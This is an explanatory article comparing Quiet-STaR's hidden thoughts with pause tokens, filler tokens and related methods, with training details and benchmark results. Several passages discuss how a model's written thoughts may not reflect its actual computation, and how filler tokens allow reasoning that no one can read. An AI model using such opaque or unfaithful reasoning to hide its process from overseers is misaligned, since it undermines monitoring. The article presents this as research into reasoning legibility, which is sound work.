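# Eric Zelikman's Quiet-STaR compared with pause tokens, filler tokens and continuous thoughts

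## How does Quiet-STaR let a model think before each word?

Quiet-STaR trains a language model to write a short run of hidden words, a "thought", after every token of a text before it predicts what comes next. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way on ordinary web pages and rewarded the thoughts that made the following text easier to predict. Other researchers have given models extra computation before an answer without using words. Some insert pause tokens, which have no content but which also appear in the model's training. Some insert filler tokens, such as a row of dots, and some feed the model's own output vectors back in as "continuous thoughts". The four methods differ in what the model can do with the extra computation, and knowing how a language model produces a single word helps explain why.

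### How a language model predicts a token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It first turns each token into an embedding, which is a vector (a long list of numbers), and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every position in the text, called the hidden state at that position. Zelikman and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, which Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced in *Mistral 7B* (2023). It has 32 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers, according to *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025).

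Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. For the tenth token, it blends information from positions one to ten, with weights that depend on the content. A small network then transforms the result. Later tokens don't affect earlier ones. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

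To write text, the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again. To train the model in next-token prediction, a program goes through existing text, checks what probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise that probability.

A standard language model does no more computation for a hard token than for an easy one. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Think before you speak* that after K tokens, the model computes exactly K hidden states in each layer before it must choose the next token. The best-known way around this limit is chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate steps in visible words before its answer. Each word it writes adds another round of computation.

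### Width and depth

Extra tokens can add width or depth to a model's computation. Width is the number of positions the model can compute over in parallel before it answers, and depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another.

If a model with 32 layers answers a 50-token question at once, its computation has a width of 50 and a depth of 32 layers. Appending ten tokens that are the same for every question raises the width to 60 but leaves the depth at 32, because the tokens are fixed in advance and the model can process them in the same pass as the question. If the model generates the ten tokens itself, the width is also 60, but the model must generate each token before it can start on the next. Goyal and colleagues put the depth in this case at roughly the number of generated tokens times the number of layers, or about 320.

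Width suits work that splits into independent parts, such as looking for ten different names in a passage. Depth matters when each step needs the previous step's result, as in following ten directions across a map. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) describe the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as doing vast parallel computation but only limited serial computation unless it has a chain of thought.

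Layer count is a rough measure of depth, because one layer contains many arithmetic steps, but it is good enough for comparing one method with another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the steps and found that one pass through Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, needs at most 4,490 in sequence, and one pass through the larger Gemma 3 27B at most 11,662. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) report that a closely related measure correlates strongly with layer count across models with downloadable weights, with some exceptions.

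When a model generates its extra tokens, the 320 layers in the example run in passes of 32, and each pass ends with the choice of a single token. In an ordinary transformer, that token is the only way for information from the late layers to reach the early layers of the next pass.

### From question sets to web text

Quiet-STaR generates its extra tokens, and it grew out of *STaR* (short for "Self-Taught Reasoner"), an earlier method for teaching models to reason. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning for questions with known answers. When it got a question wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint and let it try again. They then fine-tuned the model on the reasoning that ended in correct answers, and repeated the cycle with the improved model.

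STaR needs questions with answers. Good question sets take careful work to assemble and cover only some of the reasoning that people do. But most writing involves reasoning. A proof skips steps that the reader has to supply, and a line of dialogue makes sense only to someone who can guess what the speaker wants. Zelikman and colleagues therefore moved to web text, where the words that come next serve as the answers. They trained mostly on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages that they expected to contain many passages where reasoning helps, and also on C4, a broader collection.

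The aim of the training is to make this quantity as large as possible, on average over the text:

log p(the rest of the text | the text so far, the thought written at this point)

A thought helps real models, which are far from perfect predictors, by letting them break a hard prediction into smaller steps. According to the paper, a perfect predictor would gain nothing from the thought, because the thought adds no information to the text so far.

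### Writing a thought at every position

The paper divides the algorithm into three stages, "think", "talk" and "learn". In the "think" stage, the training program takes a stretch of 256 tokens and inserts a start-of-thought token after each one. The model then generates a thought of fixed length, for instance 12 tokens, and the program closes it with an end-of-thought token.

These two markers are new to the model, so it has to learn useful embeddings for them. Zelikman and colleagues started both from the embedding of the em dash, since writers often use it for a pause or an afterthought and the model has already learned something about that use. They also multiplied the training updates to these embeddings by 100 so they would adapt faster than the rest of the model.

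Using a separate run of the model for each thought token would be too slow. With 12-token thoughts, a stretch of 256 tokens would need 3,072 runs. Quiet-STaR needs far fewer because a single run predicts the next token at every position. Given a start-of-text marker followed by "the cat sat", the model might predict "yes" after the marker, "orange" after "the", "saw" after "cat" and "down" after "sat". Each prediction can serve as the first word of a separate thought. The next run adds a second word to every thought, so about 12 runs are enough to complete them all.

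An attention mask, a table that sets which positions each token may attend to, keeps the thoughts separate. A token inside a thought can attend only to itself, the earlier tokens of the same thought and the text before that thought. The thought after "cat" therefore has no access to the thought after "the". By the rough count above, a 12-token thought adds some 384 layers of computation before the prediction that follows it, but thoughts at neighbouring words cannot build on one another during training.

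### Mixing two predictions

At first, the thoughts make a pretrained model's predictions worse, because it wasn't trained on text with hidden thoughts in the middle of sentences. The "talk" stage therefore makes two predictions at each position, one with the thought and one without, and combines them.

The mixing head sets the proportions. It is a network of three layers that takes in the two hidden states, 8,192 numbers in all for Mistral 7B, and puts out a single weight, w. In the algorithm that Zelikman and colleagues print, the combined prediction is:

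log p(talk) = w × log p(without thought) + (1 − w) × log p(with thought)

When w is 1, the thought has no effect on the output, and when w is 0, the model uses only the prediction made after the thought. The mixing head computes a separate weight for each token it helps to predict, so a thought's influence can vary from token to token.

### Rewarding useful thoughts

In the "learn" stage, the training program scores each thought by how well the model then predicts the next several tokens of the real text. It uses several because the very next token is often a poor test. After "the person is run-", almost any model will predict "ing", with or without a thought. A thought about the subject of the passage may improve predictions only a few words later.

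Quiet-STaR scores those later tokens using teacher forcing, which supplies the true words as though the model had chosen each one correctly. Letting the model sample its own words instead would have trained it to partly disregard the words just before the one it was predicting. With 12-token thoughts, Zelikman and colleagues found that looking two tokens ahead worked better than looking one ahead. Looking further ahead did not improve accuracy any more, although the thoughts seemed more coherent to them.

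The program samples at least two thoughts at each position and compares them. The reward for a thought is:

r = ln p − ln p̄

Here p is the probability that the combined prediction gives to the true continuation after this thought, and p̄ is the average of p over all thoughts sampled at the same position.

Suppose the program scores two tokens ahead. After the first thought, the model gives the true tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, so their joint probability is 0.30. After the second thought, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.25, so the joint probability is 0.10. The average of the two joint probabilities is 0.20. The first thought's reward is ln(0.30/0.20) = ln 1.5 = 0.41, and the second's is ln(0.10/0.20) = ln 0.5 = −0.69.

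Quiet-STaR uses these rewards to train the model with REINFORCE, an old reinforcement learning technique. REINFORCE changes the model's parameters so that a thought with a positive reward becomes more likely in that context, in proportion to the reward. Basic REINFORCE would also make the second thought less likely, by an even larger step. Zelikman and colleagues left out the negative rewards because training was steadier without them, accepting that this might introduce some bias. The result is close to STaR's filter, which dropped reasoning from the training data if it led to a wrong answer.

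The reward compares thoughts only with each other. If the model would have given the true continuation a probability of 0.40 without a thought, both thoughts in the example lowered that probability, yet the first would still receive its reward of 0.41. A second training term limits the effect of such thoughts. It is the ordinary next-token loss, applied to the combined prediction, and it pushes the mixing head towards the prediction without the thought wherever thoughts make the prediction worse.

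A more obvious reward would compare the prediction after a thought with the prediction without one. Quiet-STaR tested this and found it a strong baseline. Comparing several thoughts did better by roughly half a percentage point on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths word problems, and by three points on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Nearly all of that gain came with the second thought; a third and fourth added at most 0.3 points.

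### Instability, and why the thoughts are in ordinary words

Quiet-STaR was difficult to train because the model's thoughts and the mixing head keep changing in response to each other. A thought's value depends on how much weight the mixing head gives it, and the mixing head learns how much weight to give from the thoughts the model produces.

In the worst case, the mixing head gives thoughts no weight, and the model learns nothing from a good one. Suppose one thought would let the model predict the next words perfectly and another is gibberish. If the mixing head relies wholly on the prediction made without a thought, the combined prediction is the same in both cases. Each thought then scores exactly the average, so its reward is ln 1 = 0.

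When Zelikman and colleagues removed the mixing head and used only the predictions made after thoughts, the model quickly learned to ignore the thoughts, and its performance on other tasks did not improve. This is probably because early thoughts disrupt the model's predictions, and the quickest way for it to recover its old accuracy is to attend to the text instead. The mixing head gives the model another way to recover, which leaves time for the thoughts to become useful.

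The paper reports several other failed attempts. Early trials of standard reinforcement-learning methods were unpromising. These methods estimate in advance how much reward a situation will bring, but the rewards here shifted whenever the mixing head changed. Separate output networks for thinking and talking prevented learning in every version the group tried. The group also tried the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which replaces the hard choice of a token with a smooth approximation so that training signals can flow back through it. Those signals faded to almost nothing over many tokens in a row.

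Training was generally less stable when there were more components between the model's output and its next-token prediction, so the group removed as many as they could. The thoughts in Quiet-STaR come from the same output layer and vocabulary as the model's ordinary text, mainly because this setup trained reliably.

Readable thoughts were a welcome side effect, since the reward does not depend on readability. One training text described how magnesium reacts with nitrogen to form magnesium nitride. Partway through a sentence on how to make the compound, the model generated a thought that began the equation for the reaction, starting from magnesium. This made it easier to predict that the next step was to heat the metal. Other useful thoughts were little more than guesses at the next few words. For example, the model generated "the more difficult" before a passage that called one half of a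 proof the "trickiest for students".

The thoughts Quiet-STaR generates may not show how the model reached its prediction. In their ethics statement, Zelikman and colleagues warn that nobody can know that the reasoning a model puts into words matches its internal processing. The reward doesn't ensure a match, because it measures only whether the true text became more probable. A thought that helps for some obscure reason is rewarded as much as one that helps because of its content. Zelikman and colleagues add that nothing stops the model from adopting harmful or biased reasoning if it improves prediction.

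There is still some reason to expect the words to keep roughly their usual meanings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a model that learned its vocabulary by imitating human writing starts out using words as people do, though they add that this argument weakens as other training incentives grow. Sheffield and colleagues object more firmly to methods that send training signals back through the tokens, since these could give tokens meanings that no human reader would recognise. Quiet-STaR would have been one of these methods if it had used Gumbel-Softmax, but it uses REINFORCE, which treats each sampled token as a finished choice and so sends no training signal back through it.

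### Limits of the design

Quiet-STaR generates a thought at every position in the text, whether or not it helps predict the next word. Zelikman's group suspected that extra thought makes little or no difference for most online text, which would mean that much of the computation goes to words the model would have predicted just as well without it.

The length of a thought is also fixed, so the model cannot stop early when a shorter thought would be enough, or continue when a problem needs more steps. Later systems have relaxed this limit. In *Think Anywhere in Code Generation* (2026), for example, the number and length of a programming model's thinking blocks changed during training.

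Quiet-STaR takes a lot of compute. One released version, *quietstar 8 ahead* on Hugging Face, generates 8 thought tokens before each output token, so a 100-token reply takes 800 hidden tokens. To reduce this, *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains the model to work with fewer and fewer thought tokens.

The mixing head cannot save this work, because it sets a thought's weight only after the model has generated the thought. Zelikman and colleagues suggested having the model predict the weight beforehand and skip any thought it would not use. They expected this to be harder to learn, since it is easier to tell whether a thought is useful once it exists.

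## Do thoughts in words help more than pause tokens?

Zelikman and colleagues concluded that reasoning in language is "significantly more helpful" than a pause token. They based this on comparing their own results with those Goyal's group had published for a smaller model, which was trained and scored differently. The comparison suggests that thoughts in words are easier to add to an existing model than pauses. It doesn't show that they help more than pauses in a model that learned to use pauses during pretraining, and researchers have since found ways to get good results from pauses in existing models too.

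### Quiet-STaR's results

Zelikman and colleagues tested whether training on web pages made Mistral 7B better at answering kinds of questions it had not trained on. The model saw no worked examples and wrote no visible steps before its answer. On CommonsenseQA, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to E. After training on OpenWebMath, accuracy rose from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA and from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K. Training on C4, which has less technical text, raised accuracy less, to 42.6% on CommonsenseQA and 8.1% on GSM8K.

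Longer thoughts gave larger gains. *Fast Quiet-STaR* repeated the experiment and found the same pattern:

| Mistral 7B | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No thoughts | 35.4% | 4.9% |
| 8 thought tokens | 39.3% | 7.2% |
| 12 thought tokens | 43.4% | 8.4% |
| 16 thought tokens | 45.3% | 9.8% |

With 16 thought tokens, the method also raised the scores of a second model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, from 52.4% to 66.5% on CommonsenseQA and from 11.6% to 17.7% on GSM8K.

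These gains took very little training. The repeat used 100 steps of eight stretches of text each, about 0.2 million tokens in all. With longer training, GSM8K accuracy fell again. Zelikman and colleagues had seen similar declines and suspected that the role of the thoughts drifts over time because nothing in the training ties them to the test questions.

The thoughts made a small share of hard tokens much easier to predict but didn't help with most tokens, so they barely improved prediction when averaged over a whole text. In one example Zelikman and colleagues examined, the thoughts seemed to help most where the model had to recall something, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof.

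Some of the gain on the question sets may come from learning how to answer a bare question. *Fast Quiet-STaR* also tested Mistral 7B on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks. The model scored 45.9% before training, below the 50% expected from guessing. A score that low suggests trouble with the format, which many kinds of further training might partly fix. However, Zelikman and colleagues trained a control model without thoughts on the same web pages, and report that the model with thoughts was better at predicting difficult tokens.

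Hidden thoughts also helped when the model wrote out its reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues had it write eight solutions to each of 128 GSM8K problems and took the most common answer. Adding hidden thoughts raised accuracy from 40.6% to 47.7%, or from 52 problems to 61. The sample is small, but the visible steps contributed much more than the hidden thoughts. Written solutions with a vote reached 40.6% without hidden thoughts, compared with 10.9% for hidden thoughts alone.

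### How pause training works

Goyal and colleagues trained two models from scratch on 200 billion tokens of C4, one with about a billion parameters and one with 130 million. For the pause-pretrained versions, they inserted copies of a pause token at random places in each 2,048-token sequence, adding a tenth to its length, and then cut it back to 2,048 tokens, so these models saw about a tenth less real text. The training loss covered only the real tokens, so the models were never trained to predict a pause.

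When fine-tuning on a particular task, the group instead appended 10 or 50 pauses to the end of each prompt, ignored the model's outputs until the last pause, and trained it on the answer that followed. At test time, they also appended pauses and ignored the outputs until the last one.

The group tried all four combinations of ordinary and pause training. These are the billion-parameter model's scores, taking the better of 10 and 50 pauses:

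| Task | No pauses | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (find the answer in a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| LAMBADA (predict a passage's last word) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
| Web Questions (recall facts) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| Natural Questions (recall facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
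| CoQA (answer questions about a text) | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| PIQA | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (choose the next sentence) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

With pauses in both stages, the model improved on eight of the nine tasks. The largest gain, on SQuAD, was 18 points according to Goyal and colleagues' text but 19.5 according to their detailed scores. The one-point gain on GSM8K is about the size of the variation between runs.

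Adding pause tokens only during fine-tuning gave mixed results, with small gains on about five tasks and a lower score on GSM8K. Goyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary pretraining biases a model towards quick computation, so that it can't make full use of a delay introduced later.

For most tasks, the benefit seems to have come from the extra computation before the answer rather than from more effective pretraining. The model in the "pretraining only" column was pretrained with pauses but had none at test time, and it improved clearly on only two tasks, CoQA and PIQA.

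The smaller model improved on six tasks but not on SQuAD. This surprised the group, since a small model would seem to need the extra computation more. They suggest a small model may lack the capacity to do enough different things with the added positions.

### What the comparison supports

Zelikman and colleagues compare their gains with Goyal's results for pauses added only in fine-tuning. On CommonsenseQA, thoughts added 10.9 points and pauses added 1.9. On GSM8K, thoughts added 5.0 points and pauses lowered the score by 0.6. They chose the fine-tuning-only results because Quiet-STaR also starts from a model with ordinary pretraining. That is a fair choice if the question is how to improve an existing model, but it leaves out the version of pause training that worked. With pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning, the gain was 7.9 points on CommonsenseQA, though still only 1.0 on GSM8K.

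Even these figures aren't directly comparable. Mistral 7B has more than five times as many parameters as Goyal's larger model. Goyal's group also fine-tuned on examples from each task, while Zelikman's group did not. Quiet-STaR's gains are more impressive because they came without task training, but a model without that training also has more simple mistakes left to correct. On CommonsenseQA, Zelikman's group scored a choice among five letters, where guessing gets 20%, while Goyal's model had to write out the exact answer.

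Zelikman and colleagues also describe pause training as a restricted form of Quiet-STaR in which a single pause follows every token, but Goyal's main experiments placed pauses at random in pretraining and in a block after the prompt in fine-tuning. The statement that additional pauses harmed performance on most tasks also has little support. When Goyal's group went from 10 pauses to 50 in fine-tuning only, five of the nine scores fell, but none by more than 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs.

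Thoughts also take much longer than pauses because the model has to generate them one token at a time. *Fast Quiet-STaR* reports that Mistral 7B took 3.2 seconds to write 128 tokens without thoughts and 52.7 seconds with 16-token thoughts.

Quiet-STaR clearly improved an existing model with about 0.2 million tokens of training text, while Goyal's group got little from adding pause tokens to an existing model during fine-tuning. This is likely because a pretrained model can already use words, whereas a pause token is new to it.

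To find out whether the words themselves matter, researchers would need to train the same model twice on the same text with the same number of extra tokens, using thoughts in one run and pauses in the other. Zelikman's control model used neither. Generated thoughts would still have the advantage of greater computational depth in this test, so researchers would also need a version that generates tokens without meaningful content.

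### Making pauses work in existing models

In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) came much closer to the version of pausing that Zelikman's group had described. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma models on C4 with one, two or three pauses after every token.

This time, pauses helped even though the models had ordinary pretraining. With three pauses per token, the perplexity of Gemma 3 4B on C4 fell from 10.67 to 10.36. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

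Galashov and colleagues suggest three reasons why they succeeded where Goyal's group had not. They placed pauses after every token instead of at random, used a different pause token for the first, second and third pause in a row, and gave all the pauses in a row the same position number so that the model could treat them as a single point in the text. Their models were also newer and larger, which may have helped.

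Their main proposal was to let the model decide when to stop pausing. Ordinary pause training takes the model's answer only after the last pause, even if it was ready earlier. In *Catch Your Breath*, the model can answer at any step or produce a "don't know" token to continue. With one pause available, the training program scores the model on this quantity:

(1 − d) × t₁ + d × t₂

Here d is the probability of "don't know" at the first step, t₁ is the probability of the correct token if the model answers at once, and t₂ is that probability after the pause. Suppose t₁ is 0.2 and t₂ is 0.6. The score is 0.40 when d is 0.5 and 0.56 when d is 0.9, so training makes the model more likely to wait. If t₁ were higher than t₂, training would make the model more likely to answer at once.

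Self-pacing lowered perplexity further, to 10.13. On GSM8K, after extra training on its practice problems, the model scored 47.6% without pauses, 53.2% with ordinary pauses and 53.9% with self-paced ones. Ordinary pauses therefore accounted for 5.6 of the 6.3 percentage points gained.

Like Quiet-STaR's thoughts, the extra steps mattered more in some places than others. The model tended to use few pauses after "didn", where the next token is obvious, and many after plural nouns such as "students" and "projects", where a sentence can continue in many ways. But self-pacing didn't save computation in these experiments, because the program inserted all three pauses after every token whether or not the model used them.

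The gain of about six points on GSM8K undermines the idea that pauses can do little for a pretrained model. But it isn't directly comparable to Quiet-STaR's five points, because the Gemma model had trained on similar problems and wrote out its solutions. The training was also much longer, with 6.4 million sequences (about 13 billion tokens) in the main runs with the smaller Gemma model, compared with 0.2 million sequences in the repeat of Quiet-STaR.

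### Better training or more computation?

Pauses and thoughts might also help by changing what the model learns, even if it gets no extra computation when it answers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, argue that this change in learning explains much of the benefit of fine-tuning with pauses.

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often makes it worse at tasks it learned earlier. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on one set of rules for continuing number sequences, then on a second. The model learned the second set equally well with or without pauses. But its loss on the first set (lower is better) ended near 6 without pauses and near 1.5 with a pause after every token.

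They then fine-tuned larger models on worked solutions with a pause at the end of each reasoning step. Normally, the model has to predict the first word of the next step from the hidden state at the full stop that ends the current one. With a pause in between, and no loss on predicting the pause, that hidden state can hold other information. In a test on synthetic maths problems, a simple classifier recovered the current step's answer from that hidden state 28.2% of the time, compared with 13.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

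The position of the pauses made a large difference. These are average scores for Qwen3 1.7B with the same number of pauses in each case:

| Fine-tuning method | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 51.4 | 65.2 |
| After the prompt, as in Goyal's work | 50.5 | 66.6 |
| At random places in the answer | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| Before tokens the model finds unlikely | 46.4 | 66.9 |
| At the ends of steps or code lines | 53.9 | 67.7 |

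Pauses at the ends of steps raised the average maths score of all six models tested, by 1.7 to 6.3 points. But one small test, AMC23, has a lot of weight in these averages. Qwen3 1.7B solved four more of its 40 competition problems with pauses, which accounts for about 2.0 of the model's 2.5-point gain.

The clearest evidence for an effect on training comes from a reinforcement learning experiment. The models wrote their answers without pauses, and the training program inserted pauses only when it calculated the updates. Average accuracy still rose by 1.3 points for one model and 0.4 for another. Those gains can't come from extra computation at answer time, but they are small. Goyal's SQuAD result is evidence against a training effect, since pauses in pretraining alone gave only 2 of the 19.5 points.

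*Fast Quiet-STaR* raises the same question about thoughts in words by training a model with 16 thought tokens, then 12, then 8, and finally none. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model for predicting text as well without thoughts as the earlier version did with them.

Mistral 7B averaged 32.0% across four question sets before training, 39.2% with Quiet-STaR's 16-token thoughts, and 41.0% after the thoughts were gradually removed. The final model was as fast as the original. The accuracy of its written solutions on GSM8K, with a vote over six attempts, also rose from 43.3% to 52.4%. Going straight from 16 thought tokens to none lowered accuracy by 5.2 points.

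On these tests, much of Quiet-STaR's gain can therefore remain without hidden thoughts at answer time. Thoughts still helped to some extent. The best average for Mistral 7B, 43.1%, came from a model that still used 12 thought tokens. On Qwen2.5 7B, Quiet-STaR with 16-token thoughts averaged 57.5%, and the version without thoughts averaged 54.4%.

### Longer thoughts in pretraining

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, took the idea behind Quiet-STaR in the opposite direction, with far longer thoughts. Their method, developed at Nvidia, applies reinforcement learning near the end of pretraining. The model writes a chain of thought before a token of ordinary text and receives this reward:

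r = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p̄(next token | text)

The second term is the no-thought baseline. It comes from a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions, so it improves as the model does. A thought gets a positive reward only if it makes the true token more likely than the baseline does.

In the algorithm as published, however, the baseline has no effect on the updates. The training program samples several thoughts at each position and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. Every reward in the group contains the same baseline term, so the subtraction removes it. If one thought gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.3, their rewards are 0.35 above and 0.35 below the average, whatever the baseline was. As in Quiet-STaR, each thought is scored only relative to the others sampled at the same position.

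The larger differences are that RLP has no mixing head and keeps the negative signals that Quiet-STaR dropped. It also trains the model only on the tokens of its thoughts, which probably keeps the model from learning to ignore them, a tendency Zelikman's group saw without a mixing head. Finally, RLP thinks at one random position per document rather than at every position, which leaves room for thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens.

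RLP's thoughts needed to be long. With a limit of 64 tokens per thought, a small Qwen model averaged 11.5% on maths and science tests, well below its score before RLP. With a limit of 2,048 it averaged 42.2%, and doubling the limit again barely raised the score.

In the main experiment, RLP raised Qwen3 1.7B's average score from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same text raised it to 30.9%. Extra computation during training doesn't explain the difference. In a separate test, a model trained with RLP on 170 million tokens averaged 43.4%, while one that used the same amount of computation for ordinary training on 6 billion tokens averaged 38.0%.

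A 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model improved much more with RLP, from 42.8% to 61.3%. But after both versions of that model went through the same later training in reasoning, the gap shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8, so most of RLP's gain could also come from the later training. For the small Qwen model, the gap after later training was 3.2 points.

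## Can a model compute over tokens that say nothing?

Some large language models can compute over meaningless tokens even without training for it, though the gains vary widely between models and tasks. Filler tokens are ordinary text, so unlike pause tokens they need no new embedding, and anyone can add them to a prompt between the question and the answer. They allow more parallel computation but don't add sequential steps. The first tests, in 2023, found no benefit.

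### Early tests

Chain of thought might help because of what the words mean, or only because extra tokens give the model more computation. To test this, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter assistant with rows of dots. The rows ranged from no dots to the length of the longest reasoning the model had written for the question. The dots didn't raise accuracy on any of eight multiple-choice tests, and they lowered it slightly on some.

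Even written reasoning added less than five points on seven of these eight tests, so they left little room for a gain. On the eighth, a set of algebra word problems called AQuA, written reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. Dots didn't raise accuracy there either, which is stronger evidence that this model couldn't use them.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) report that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 also scored no better with filler tokens than without. They thought that transformers might be unable to use filler at all, or that these models might never have learned to and the tests may not have suited it. To find out, they trained small models on a task designed for parallel computation.

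### Teaching a small model to use dots

In the 3SUM task, the model gets a list of numbers and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero. Each digit position is added separately, and only the last digit of each sum counts. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three numbers qualify, because their first digits add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and their second digits to 0 + 3 + 7 = 10, and both sums end in 0.

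Attention relates positions two at a time, so a search through triples is hard to fit into a few layers. With dots, the model can split the search into pairs:

1. At each dot, the model adds one pair of numbers. For 10 and 73, the result is 83.
2. In the next layer, it checks at each dot whether a third number would bring the sum to 00. For 83, that number is 27.
3. At the answer position, it checks whether any dot holds a match.

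A list of 12 numbers has 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. No dot depends on another dot's result, so the model can process all the pairs at once.

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on ten million examples. With lists of six three-digit numbers, it learned the task with or without dots. With lists of 12, it reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without, even though the version without dots made five times as many passes through the data.

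The dots only helped after a particular kind of training, in which half of the examples contained dots and the other half contained worked solutions that listed the sum of every pair. When the group trained a model on dots alone, with lists of 14 numbers, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without dots. They also tried serial worked solutions, which checked a triple's second digits only if the first digits had added up to zero. Eight of nine models trained this way failed to use the dots, and the ninth hardly needed them.

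That was a reason to doubt that ordinary language models would learn to use filler, because people mostly write out their reasoning in steps that depend on earlier ones. Pfau's group thought that whether models learned to use it would depend on how often natural text contains reasoning that a model can do in parallel.

To check whether the model was computing at the dots, the group froze all of it except the last attention layer, which they retrained to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. A model trained on an easier version of the task, which needs no dots, reached perfect accuracy with 2% of them.

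A second task showed another use for filler. The model had to count pairs that add up to zero, but the program had shifted every digit by an amount that only the last token of the input revealed, so the model couldn't work on the numbers as it read them. Repeating the shifted numbers as filler let the model process them after the shift was revealed. Its best accuracy rose from 78.7% to 93.6%, close to the 95.1% it reached with worked solutions.

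### What extra tokens can add in theory

Theorists compare transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, with the number of gates growing no faster than some fixed power of the input length. TC0 also allows gates that take a majority vote over their inputs. Parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, is in TC0 but not in AC0.

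In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Earlier work had shown that it can't solve problems outside TC0. They showed that it can solve every problem in TC0 by using the blank tokens as storage.

In 3SUM, for example, the task is to determine whether any three positions i, j and k hold numbers that add up to zero. With 12 numbers, there are 12³ = 1,728 ways to choose i, j and k, and the general construction uses one blank token for each. The model tests the condition at every token simultaneously, then uses attention to check whether any test succeeded. The proof assumes a slightly idealised form of attention, in which each attention head takes information only from the highest-scoring positions.

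This result doesn't establish that a transformer without blank tokens would do worse. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that it would, but only for models with constant precision, where the numbers inside the model don't get more digits as the input gets longer. Such models can solve every problem in AC0 with polynomially many pause tokens, but only some of those problems without any.

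That version of the proof allows completely different parameters for each input length. If one procedure must produce the parameters for every length, the proof covers only models with a fixed number of layers and requires a quasi-polynomial number of tokens, which eventually outgrows any polynomial. If precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, pause tokens let the model solve everything in TC0. No one has proved whether it could do so without them, because mathematicians know too little about the limits of TC0 circuits.

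Assuming standard conjectures in complexity theory, a model can't solve some problems however many blank tokens it has. Examples are graph connectivity, which asks whether a path joins two points in a network, and working out the final order after a long series of shuffles. These problems need more sequential steps as the network or series grows. A model can get those steps from chain of thought or by running its layers repeatedly. London and Kanade also proved that, at constant precision, adding enough layers always makes new problems solvable, even for models that already have polynomially many pause tokens.

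The theorems describe inputs that grow without limit, so a real model may still have enough layers for a small network. They also don't show that training will find the right parameters. When London and Kanade trained two-layer models on parity, none did better than chance until the training data included hints. For the models with pause tokens, the hints marked whether the input contained at least one 1, at least two, and so on. With hints, the models with pause tokens learned to handle longer strings than either kind of model without them. Of the two kinds without pause tokens, the ordinary model, in which each position can draw only on earlier positions, was guessing at random by 100 bits, while the model in which every position could draw on the whole string stayed nearly perfect until about 200 bits.

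### Larger models use filler without special training

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested newer models on 907 competition maths problems, most of them easy ones from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests. The models had to answer with only a number and no reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems. With the numbers 1 to 300 added after each problem, it solved 51%. Dots and "lorem ipsum" dummy text worked about as well as the numbers.

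Showing the problem five times also raised accuracy to 51%. The repeats have meaning but add no new information. They probably help for the same reason as the repeated numbers in Pfau's second task. In the first copy, the hidden states for early words can't reflect later words, but every word in a second copy can draw on the whole problem.

Greenblatt also tested generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the models:

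| Model | Competition maths, filler | Competition maths, repeats | Arithmetic, filler | Arithmetic, repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +5.8 | +6.0 | +11.9 | +13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +6.7 | +7.5 | +13.6 | +17.1 |
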